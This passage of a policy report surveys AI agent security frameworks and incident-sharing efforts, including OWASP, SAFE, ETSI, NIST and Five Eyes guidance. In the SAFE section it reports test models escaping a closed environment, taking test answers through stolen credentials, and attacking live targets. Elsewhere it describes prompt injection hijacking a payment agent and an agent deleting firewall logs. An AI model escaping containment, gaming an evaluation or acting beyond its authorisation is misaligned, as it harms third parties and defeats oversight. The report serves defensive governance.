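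A company with a poor result can add controls designed for agents, such as credentials that expire quickly, or it can limit what the agent may do. For example, the wholesaler could let the agent prepare payments and have an employee send them. The option to limit the agent is probably the framework's most useful feature, since a small firm can do this the same day without buying anything.

The agent scale is a rough guide to risk. An in-house agent that only looks up stock levels is at AT5, the same level as one that pays suppliers. Staff tools at AT0 may be riskier than approved assistants higher on the scale, and an organisation can't score a tool it doesn't know about. At the launch, Sotiropoulos partly addressed this by telling organisations to find their most advanced agents first and prioritise the riskiest work.

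Companies also score themselves. Michael Saleme points out in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that two organisations can both claim Level 3 when one relied on its own staff's word and the other on an outside team that attacked its agents and published the evidence. He proposes a third scale for the type of evidence, which would also limit what a company may claim. For example, a tester who sees a payment service reject an oversized order at the point of entry could report the rejection but not claim that the service enforces its limit, because nobody checked what happens when payments settle.

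This objection matters most when a company shows its score to a partner. The wholesaler can still use an honest self-assessment to decide where to spend money. But in the two-firm example, a firm needed good evidence of its partner's protection before paying for expensive measures, and the partner's self-assigned level is weak evidence.

### How much the ranking is worth

OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models offers a limited test of ranking by expert opinion. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in September, and Steve Wilson, who founded that list, said the team had tested the experts' views against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity called it the first edition to check the ranking against a large body of incident data. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than is safe, rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third.

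Bargury said that expert opinion and incident data matched most clearly on this risk, so the data didn't simply replace expert judgment. Companies also gave AI systems far more tools between the two editions, so the risk itself may have grown. He did not say where expert opinion and the data differed, which would be more useful to know. The agentic list came out nine months earlier, and its leaders have not described a comparison on that scale.

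Incident data is biased toward failures that are easy to notice and to attribute to an agent. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but an assistant that emails documents to a stranger may go unnoticed for months. When an agent misleads an employee into approving a fraud, the company may record it as the employee's mistake.

Even a perfect industry ranking could be the wrong order for a particular company. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance each year of a goal hijack that would cost $10,000, and a 1% chance of a cascading failure that would cost $1 million. Its expected annual losses are $2,000 from the hijack and $10,000 from the cascading failure. If the controls cost the same and work equally well, the firm should start with cascading failures, even though they are ranked eighth. A firm with a single agent can leave out ASI07, which covers insecure communication between agents.

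Such a firm can use the list to find things to check and to give its staff and suppliers common names for them. OWASP has been a little careless with the names. Its press release called the top risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while the leaders' article, published at the same time, called it "Agent Goal Hijack".

OWASP's evidence of success is mostly about reach. People downloaded the new language-model list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, and the project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show demand for the guidance, but they don't show whether the readers' agents have fewer flaws.

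### Checklists and sales pitches

A company that treats the ten risks as a checklist might buy a filter for prompt injection and mark ASI01 as done, even though some attacks would still get through.

OWASP (2025) presents the list as a "clear starting point" rather than complete protection. In a slide deck, Sotiropoulos warns against treating assurance as "one and done" and recommends regular simulated attacks. In September, Wilson advised assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and enforcing limits on what it can reach. That advice is sound, and David C recommends the same. But the list sets no pass mark, so a customer can't use it alone to decide whether a supplier has done enough.

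Sotiropoulos has also acknowledged the opposite problem, that busy teams can't absorb a constant flow of new guidance. He called it a "cognitive tax" and offered the maturity framework as a simpler way to decide what to do. The project nevertheless keeps adding documents, including guides to MCP servers and a document that maps its advice to other frameworks.

The complaint that the list helps vendors sell products is harder to answer. When the project began taking sponsors in November 2024, OWASP (2024) named 11, all of which sold security products or services. Later sponsors include broader technology companies such as ByteDance, announced the following April (OWASP, 2025), but most sponsors are still security firms. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* form lists Gold sponsorship at $35,000 a year for large companies and Silver at $7,500 for small start-ups. In return, sponsors get their logo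 in every document the project produces, joint webinars, and badges for their own websites.

Vendors quickly put the agentic list to commercial use. OWASP's press release included an endorsement from the security company HUMAN, which wrote that "these are the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for" and recommended its own product. Palo Alto Networks, one of the first sponsors, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) on the day of the release. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) noted that larger security firms had bought five of its former sponsors, and took this as a sign that its frameworks help shape the market. Companies buy start-ups for many reasons, so the purchases are weak evidence of the guidance's quality.

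OWASP states in *Become A Sponsor* that sponsorship does not affect how the project is run. The rules support this claim with respect to voting, since sponsors cannot buy votes. But a sponsor's employees can still earn votes through their work, and an employee whose job includes writing for OWASP has more time for it than a volunteer with an unrelated job.

Still, much of the resulting advice does not seem aimed only at selling software. Sotiropoulos tells companies to give agents narrow permissions and to require approval for individual actions, which a firm can often do with the systems it already has. He also recommends "intent firewalls", a less familiar kind of product that buyers should be more careful about.

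Two of the project's recent steps could make the list easier to enforce. The first maps the ten risks to AIUC-1, a separate set of requirements for AI agents, so a customer could ask for specific requirements instead of a general promise to address goal hijacking. The second is the Agent Control Standard, which its developers donated to the project and OWASP announced in September 2026. It is meant to extend the guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

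## Sharing findings: the Open Secure AI Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum

OWASP's volunteers ranked the risks of agents largely on expert opinion, partly because companies rarely publish what goes wrong with their agents. Firms can also cooperate by sharing that information. If one company finds hidden instructions in a tool's description, its warning lets every other user remove the tool, whichever baseline they follow. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for reporting systems like those in healthcare and transport, because many of AI's risks may appear only after a model is in use.

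### The July 2026 breaches and a new alliance

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. One attack spread to a real security company's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

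NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, between the two disclosures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the reason for the alliance was that closed AI models had "blocked essential forensics" at Hugging Face, while an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had helped contain the intrusion (quoted in Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*). He has a fair point about what defenders need in an emergency, but the argument also suits NVIDIA, which sells the chips that companies use to run such models.

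By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Intel, Visa and BlackRock. Amazon joined that day, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members on 2 September, when NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The alliance was formed in response to the July breaches, but the companies whose models caused them were not members.

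Members also contribute software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Amazon's Cedar, which is the policy engine in TM Forum's family-data demonstration, and parts of an Uber system that traces an agent's actions back to the original prompt. Uber runs that system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC questioned how anyone would validate code that so many people contribute and manage in the open.

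### What companies would report

On 4 August the alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the work. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would look for recurring failures and recommend controls against them. The drafters want model developers, companies that use agents, cloud and tool providers, and independent researchers to take part. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

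Members would have to report an AI system that:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation

They would also report certain near misses. The duty would apply even if the model treated the situation as a simulation. Developers might otherwise use that to excuse failures during tests.

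Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

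Suppose the wholesaler discovers on a Monday that its currency converter has been sending suppliers' bank details to the converter's developer. The wholesaler warns the suppliers immediately and reports to SAFE by Friday. It also preserves the prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials and records of who approved what. The converter's description would probably be the most useful item, because other members could search their own systems for the same text.

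The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could turn such a report into a detection rule or a reusable test. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections by default and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft also suggests independent checks that a test environment is isolated. Such a check could have caught Anthropic's configuration error.

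The wholesaler's agent paid the sixth invoice to a thief, but it used valid credentials and disclosed nothing confidential, so none of the three categories clearly covers the theft. Other companies whose agents pay invoices would still want to know about it.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails. Near misses never make the news, and they are the easiest incidents for a company to withhold because no outside victim will complain. Krell also says that existing channels for reporting software flaws suit agents poorly, because there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

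SAFE does not appear to be operating yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments, and the alliance does not seem to have announced a launch since.

### What protects the reporter

SAFE promises confidentiality and a focus on learning instead of blame, but it offers no formal safe harbour, a legal guarantee that nobody could use a report against the company that made it. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, though he was describing companies that had chosen to join.

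SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System but lacks much of its protection. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, does not use the reports to punish people. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA's system does not cover accidents or crimes.

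SAFE has no regulator to waive penalties, and it would cover the serious incidents that NASA's system leaves out. Its reports would also be harder to anonymise. Anyone in the industry would recognise the Hugging Face breach even with the names removed, while a pilot's account of a near miss could fit hundreds of flights.

### The Frontier Model Forum's smaller circle

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members include the three developers missing from NVIDIA's alliance. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, about threats such as attempts to manipulate a model, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

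In a small group of developers that build similar systems, each can quickly use another's warnings, and a member that never contributes is easy to notice. But the exchange is private, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share. A company like the wholesaler, whose agent depends on a member's model, gets a warning only if the developer decides to pass it on.

The Frontier Model Forum's public June 2026 brief on agent security summarizes practices but does not release findings. The Forum drew on discussions with security experts inside and outside its membership. The brief cites only public documents in its notes and describes no incident that a member reported.

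The brief discusses how security can make agents less useful more openly than most industry guidance does. One measure it discusses is to forbid any agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and outside communication. The Forum accepts that this restriction may make an agent less useful. For an email agent, it suggests milder limits, such as reading messages only from trusted senders or writing only to approved recipients.

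Another option is to grant permissions for one task and revoke them immediately afterwards. This suits an agent that makes a single payment, but not one that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. The Forum regards recurring tasks like this as a main benefit of agents. Monitoring also has a drawback, because a company that watches an agent closely enough to catch an attack may also see users' private information.

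Like CoSAI, the Forum warns that human approval can become a formality. It adds that people cannot practically review every output when many agents work in parallel and influence one another.

For stronger protection, the brief describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's command into code in a restricted language. An interpreter runs the code and tracks where each piece of data came from. The wholesaler could use this tracking to refuse any payment to an account number that came from an invoice. The Forum still recommends also using classifiers, since fixed rules alone may restrict an agent too much.

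The Forum leaves companies to weigh these trade-offs without figures, though its members could probably supply some. Knowing how often users approve a harmful request, for example, would help the wholesaler decide whether to pay for a human check. The big developers have data that no outside researcher has.

### The August call for collective action

In late August, after the July breaches, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. The letter had more than 130 partners according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, and more than 150 signatories according to TechInformed's later *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several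 large banks.

The signatories agreed that current security practices will not be enough, that more defenders should get AI models capable of security work, and that the response must be global. They made requests of organisations in general, security companies and their technology partners, governments, and frontier AI developers. OpenAI and its partners called for sharing tools, playbooks and credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source software maintainers.

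A company can sign an open letter without changing what it does. Joining Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June, involves more. Participants have a shared response team and a single process for disclosing flaws in critical open-source software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all joined, so they are evidently willing to cooperate on flaws in software that the whole industry uses. Under SAFE, they would report the failures of their own models, which is more embarrassing and could bring lawsuits. They may have other reasons for staying out, such as the alliance's strong preference for open models.

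### Why companies hold back

In 2003 the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. They were thinking of the US information sharing and analysis centres, where firms in one industry, such as banking, exchange warnings. In their model, a firm that receives a partner's information gets some of the benefit of the partner's security spending without paying for it.

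In this example, two identical firms could each lose 1,000 in a breach. A firm's effective protection, *z*, is its own spending plus, if the other firm shares, half of what the other firm spends. The probability of a breach is 0.4 / (1 + *z*/100), so it is 40% with no protection, and each additional unit of protection reduces it by less. Each firm first decides whether to share, and then how much to spend.

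Without sharing, a firm does best to spend 100. Its risk falls to 20%, so it expects to lose 200 and has a total cost of 300. If both share, each needs to spend only 67 for the same 20% risk, and the total falls to 267. The table gives one firm's total cost in each case.

| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | 267 | 300 |
| **Firm withholds** | 250 | 300 |

A firm that withholds while its partner shares pays only 250, because the partner gets no help, goes back to spending 100, and passes on half the benefit. Withholding never raises a firm's costs and sometimes lowers them by 17, so both firms may withhold and end up paying 300 each. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that without an added incentive to share, firms will free ride on one another.

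Sharing also lowers spending further than it should. Two firms that minimised their combined cost would each spend about 97, because each would count the benefit to the other, and their costs would fall to 260. Warnings about agents may have the opposite effect, because a company that learns of an attack it had never considered could well decide to spend more.

Any cost of reporting makes the problem worse. Mutual sharing saves each firm 33 in this example, so if a report costs more than that in legal fees and lost customers, even two perfectly honest partners are better off staying silent.

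Those costs can be large. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their stock market value within two days of announcing a breach, or $210 million for a company worth $10 billion. A confidential report should do less damage than an announcement if it stays confidential, but SAFE's draft also calls for members to publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate.

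Experts disagree about whether reporting AI incidents increases a company's legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer said that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that took part and acted on what it learned can show a court that it behaved reasonably. Her argument is weaker for a company that read a warning and did nothing, because the same records would help the plaintiff.

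### What sharing has achieved

There is little published evidence on whether members of industry sharing centres suffer fewer breaches than similar companies outside them. There is better data on what sharing groups circulate. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people that published a list of malicious web domains. Existing detection services already knew 58.4% of the domains when the group listed them. They knew only 25.1% of the domains that exploited the pandemic, the group's original subject, but such domains made up at most 3.6% of the list.

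The volunteers thus spent most of their effort on threats that others already covered, although their work added most when the threat was new. The same could happen to SAFE. Reports of stolen passwords would largely repeat what existing centres circulate, but few other channels would carry a report of an agent that escaped from a test.

Sharing can also decline over time. The US government runs an automated exchange for technical signs of attack, such as the addresses of hostile servers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of these signs shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Companies had legal protection for sharing throughout those years, so protection alone was not enough to sustain it.

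### The US law on sharing threat information

That protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the law shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. For this narrow purpose, it gives companies more protection than TM Forum's antitrust notices, which only limit the damages a court can award.

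The Act protects a company for sharing information but doesn't protect it for the conduct it reports. If a developer told SAFE that its model had broken into another firm, the victim could still sue over the break-in. It is also unclear how much of a SAFE report would count as threat information under the Act's 2015 definitions. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that the definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

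The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since kept it in force through short extensions, with some lapses. The latest runs until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the law only to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

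Daniel has not seen much change in how existing groups share. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is a greater concern for SAFE because most of its prospective members have never reported an agent's failures to anyone outside their own company.

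## The ETSI baseline and other work led by governments and formal bodies

Governments can protect companies that share findings, and they can also write a baseline and pass it to a formal standards body. The UK did this with the baseline that became EN 304 223, the European Standard on securing AI models and systems.

### From a UK code to a European Standard

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the ETSI standard draws mainly on that code and on a set of guidelines from CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

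ETSI's committee on securing AI turned the code into a technical specification, which ETSI completed on 15 April 2025. A European Standard also needs the approval of national standards bodies. They reviewed and voted on the draft between 8 September and 8 December 2025, and ETSI published the standard that December as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code" on which the standard is based.

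National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025. This procedure spares suppliers from meeting a different national baseline in each European country. No consortium can force another body to withdraw its work. CoSAI, for example, can't make OWASP withdraw a competing list, even though it can give OWASP a committee seat.

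Adoption by a national body does not oblige companies to comply. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation tied to the standard.

### Thirteen principles and five roles

The standard has 13 principles, which follow an AI system from design to disposal.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff in AI threats; design for security as well as performance; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible |
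| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
| Deployment | Inform and support users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Provide updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models safely |

These principles contain 72 provisions. Of those, 49 use "shall", which marks a requirement in ETSI's documents, and the other 23 use only "should", which marks a recommendation.

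ETSI divides the people and organisations involved into five groups. In the wholesaler's case, the company that made the model is a developer. The wholesaler is both a developer and a system operator, because it built the agent and also runs it. The accounting service controls the invoice data, so it is probably a data custodian. The employee who asks for the payments is an end-user, and the supplier whose money went to the thief is an affected entity. (ETSI defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems, presumably meaning that the effects reach them indirectly.)

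ETSI assigns most of the duties to both developers and operators, whereas CoSAI's responsibility framework calls for exactly one accountable party per component. Under ETSI, for example, both must ensure that a system can withstand attacks, so after a theft the model's developer and the wholesaler could each blame the other.

ETSI is clearer about warnings. A developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell operators, and operators must tell end-users. The model's developer would therefore have to warn the wholesaler that hidden text could redirect the agent, and the wholesaler would have to warn the employee. A shared rule helps because the wholesaler can't get this information by improving its own defences.

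### A closer look at permissions

Provision 5.1.2-6 is the closest the standard comes to a rule for agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data, developers and operators must give it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risks of those permissions. The rule covers external systems, so it would apply to the agent's access to the accounting service.

Suppose the wholesaler gave its agent an administrator's login because that was quicker to set up. The agent could then edit supplier records and create new users, which it doesn't need to do to pay invoices. An assessor could compare the agent's permissions with its task and find that the wholesaler had broken the rule.

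The sixth payment is harder to judge because the agent used its permission to send money, which it needs. If the wholesaler describes the agent's function as "paying invoices", the wholesaler may conform even though the agent can pay anyone. The same permission is too broad if the function is described as "paying approved suppliers at the accounts on file". ETSI leaves the description to the companies. The risk assessment might reveal the problem, but the provision doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

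The provision also doesn't cover how long a permission should last or whether a second agent may inherit it. CoSAI's identity paper deals with both.

### Applying the standard to agents

ETSI never mentions AI agents in the standard. It defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions, which is probably broad enough to include an agent that decides to pay an invoice. But its examples are better suited to a company that trains models than to one that runs agents. ETSI lists indirect prompt injection as a risk in the introduction, but the attacks it names in the provision on threat modelling are data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about that data.

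The wording is weakest on human control and monitoring, which matter a great deal for agents. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility and three of the four on monitoring are only recommendations. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs, so the wholesaler could conform without anyone looking at them.

The requirement to withstand attacks, by contrast, is too strict to apply literally. It would exclude any agent that reads text from outsiders, because every model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition was vulnerable to prompt injection. ETSI accepts in another provision that some risk will remain, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough.

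A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing systems against the standard. Some checks are simple, such as whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, or whether a developer has released the fingerprints that let customers verify a model's files. Testing is a weaker point, because ETSI requires security tests but only recommends independent testers. A company can test its own agent and still conform, so customers should ask who did the testing.

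### NIST's questions and the industry's answers

NIST, the US standards agency, does not regulate AI companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, aims to produce voluntary guidelines that inform industry-led standards. It also aims to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make other governments reluctant to rely on NIST alone.

NIST had already asked the public for advice in January, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 80 substantive comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

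Industry groups differed over how detailed NIST's guidance should be. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them much safer. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) called for "rigorous, well-grounded guidance", partly because agents are hard to evaluate. NIST could satisfy both by setting a precise test and letting companies choose how to pass it.

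Several companies asked for resources that one firm would have little reason to build for everyone else. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Google's request for benchmarks designed for agents and Lockheed Martin's request for a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The wholesaler's loss might not count under those definitions, and it does not clearly fit any of SAFE's reporting categories either.

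A comment from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that carries out 100,000 tasks a year would fail 100 times at the lower figure and once at the higher one.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting for agents. Respondents were self-selected, and many had an interest in selling products or avoiding rules, but their agreement is still notable.

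### NIST's work on identity

NIST's most concrete work concerns how companies identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The candidate standards include OAuth and MCP.

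The project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It would therefore help the wholesaler control its own agent, but would help the accounting service less when an unknown company's agent requests data. Two industry coalitions asked NIST for help with the related problem of telling people, authorised agents and malicious bots apart (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

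In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) urged companies to build on the identity standards they already have. According to NIST, many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. The theft of Drift's tokens supports this view, since tokens that never expire were a bad idea long before agents existed. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that Fisher began.

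### The joint guidance from five countries

On 1 May, CISA and partners from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Unlike the ETSI standard, the guidance deals specifically with agents. It groups their risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

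One of its examples is an attack that needs no hidden text. A company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The company should have checked the employee's authority as well as the agent's, and kept the agent from writing to the logs.

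The agencies recommend registering every agent and denying access to unregistered ones. They advise companies to give agents little autonomy at first, expand it gradually, and be able to restore an earlier working version of an agent. They suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

Approval by several agents could give false comfort if they all run on the same model, because a forged invoice that fools one may well fool the others. Suppose each agent misses 10% of forgeries. Three agents would all miss the same forgery in 1 of 1,000 cases if their weaknesses were unrelated, but in 1 of 10 if they were identical. Nagaraj and Lee's warning about dependence on one model applies here too.

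The agencies' overall advice is stricter than their list of controls suggests. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would probably not let an agent pay suppliers. Yet the agencies also give detailed advice on high-impact actions, perhaps because they expect many companies to ignore the limit.

### How far the agencies and CoSAI differ

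The agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline. CoSAI, by contrast, argued in its paper on MCP that existing frameworks assume that components follow predefined logic, which language models do not.

However, the agencies do not claim that existing methods are enough. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that security tools have gaps, standards are immature, and governance methods designed for people don't always work for agents. The two sides also recommend very similar controls.

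| Subject | Five Eyes agencies | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own keys or certificates | Each agent has a separate identity |
| Permission checks | A central policy service checks every request | Checks at every step of a task |
| Credentials | Issued only when needed for high-impact actions | Short-lived for high-risk agents |
| Delegation | Needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what | Permissions never grow and should shrink at each step |
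| Logs | Agents cannot write to them | Tamper-proof |
| Human approval | Required before high-impact actions | Required above a threshold |
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | No such limit, but extra tests for the most independent agents |

A bank would build much the same system from either column. The two differ little even on human approval. Under both, the online shop could refund a $60 kettle automatically but would have an employee check a $600 refund, provided it classed the larger sum as high-impact. However, the agencies' advice on human approval omits CoSAI's warning about approval fatigue.

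CoSAI and the agencies disagree mainly about which tasks companies should give to agents. This is unsurprising, since CoSAI's sponsors include companies that sell agents and the models behind them, while the agencies have to deal with the consequences when a power grid or a ministry fails. The agencies' limit would protect a cautious company better than any single control in the table, but the company would give up much of what agents could do.

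Research suggests that older security methods help companies secure AI agents but are not enough on their own. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) applies established security principles to agents, presents 11 real attacks and identifies open research problems.

### The ITU's new work and its letters to other bodies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, writes technical standards through study groups. On 9 April 2026 its security group, Study Group 17, created Question 16, a standing area of work on the security of AI and agents. By the end of its June meeting, the group had 25 projects on agents, 17 of them new (ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026)). Only one, a general text on security requirements for AI systems, had reached the stage where the ITU consults governments before final approval.

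In June the study group also approved a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, with a chair from Thales and a vice-chair from Huawei (ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026)). The focus group does preparatory work for standards but does not issue them. According to its terms of reference, existing identity frameworks are mainly for people and services that don't change, so they don't fully handle an agent that delegates tasks or changes its behaviour. ITU suggests studying how an agent could prove its authority to make a payment, which would be directly useful to the wholesaler. The terms exclude agent protocols, so the group will not write an alternative to MCP.

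The ITU launched the group on 9 July, opened it to outside specialists, and planned its first meeting for November in Paris. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the ITU cannot enforce its standards and that companies will establish their own practices in the meantime. That seems likely, given that MCP went through two major revisions in the eight months to July.

With so many bodies at work, duplication is a serious risk. Standards bodies try to avoid it through liaison statements, which are formal letters that share plans or ask for cooperation. On 26 June, the ITU's Study Group 17 wrote to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where King and colleagues submitted their draft on agent identity. It asked the IETF's leaders to list where the two bodies' projects overlap in a table and to consider a common approach to identity for people and agents, with a deadline of 31 August. A month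 later, the ITU invited the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, to join the focus group.

A liaison statement can request cooperation but cannot compel it. IETF volunteers would have to spend time comparing the IETF's work with 25 projects, most of which have only just begun. Study Group 17 could also reduce the overlap within its own programme, where six of the 25 projects deal mainly with identity.

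Citations are another, looser form of coordination. The Five Eyes agencies list the ETSI standard, the UK code, NIST's risk framework and OWASP's agentic Top 10 as further reading. A company can use these references to find the documents, but it still has to work out what to do when they differ.

### How voluntary documents become binding

A large customer can make a voluntary baseline a condition of sale. In the UK, NHS England has written to its current suppliers about their shared responsibility for cyber security. It wants "more direct, proportionate engagement" with them, building on an earlier supply chain charter (HTN). The letter covers cyber security in general, but a health service could ask suppliers to conform to EN 304 223 in the same way. For agents in particular, the Five Eyes agencies advise buyers to consult CISA's minimum requirements for a software bill of materials, a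 list of a product's components.

Contracts can extend the same requirements to smaller companies. Under ETSI's standard, a developer or operator must investigate any external provider it chooses and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. Its contracts with cloud companies should support compliance, and its contracts with end-users should set out how it will help them after an incident. If enough companies did this, the standard would spread from customers to their suppliers. Most such contracts are private, so outsiders cannot count how many cite the standard.

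A contract also needs a penalty that outweighs the savings from breaking it. In the two-firm example, when protection cost 150, a firm saved 50 by dropping out while its partner stayed protected. A penalty just above 50 would remove that gain if the partner were sure to notice. If the partner had only a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed 200. Vague requirements raise the necessary penalty because they make a breach harder to prove.

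Regulation is the strongest route, and the UK has used it before with a similar document. The government published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Since April 2024, UK law has made three of the code's main rules compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. EN 304 223 has also gone from a government code to an ETSI specification to a European Standard, but no law yet requires companies to follow it.

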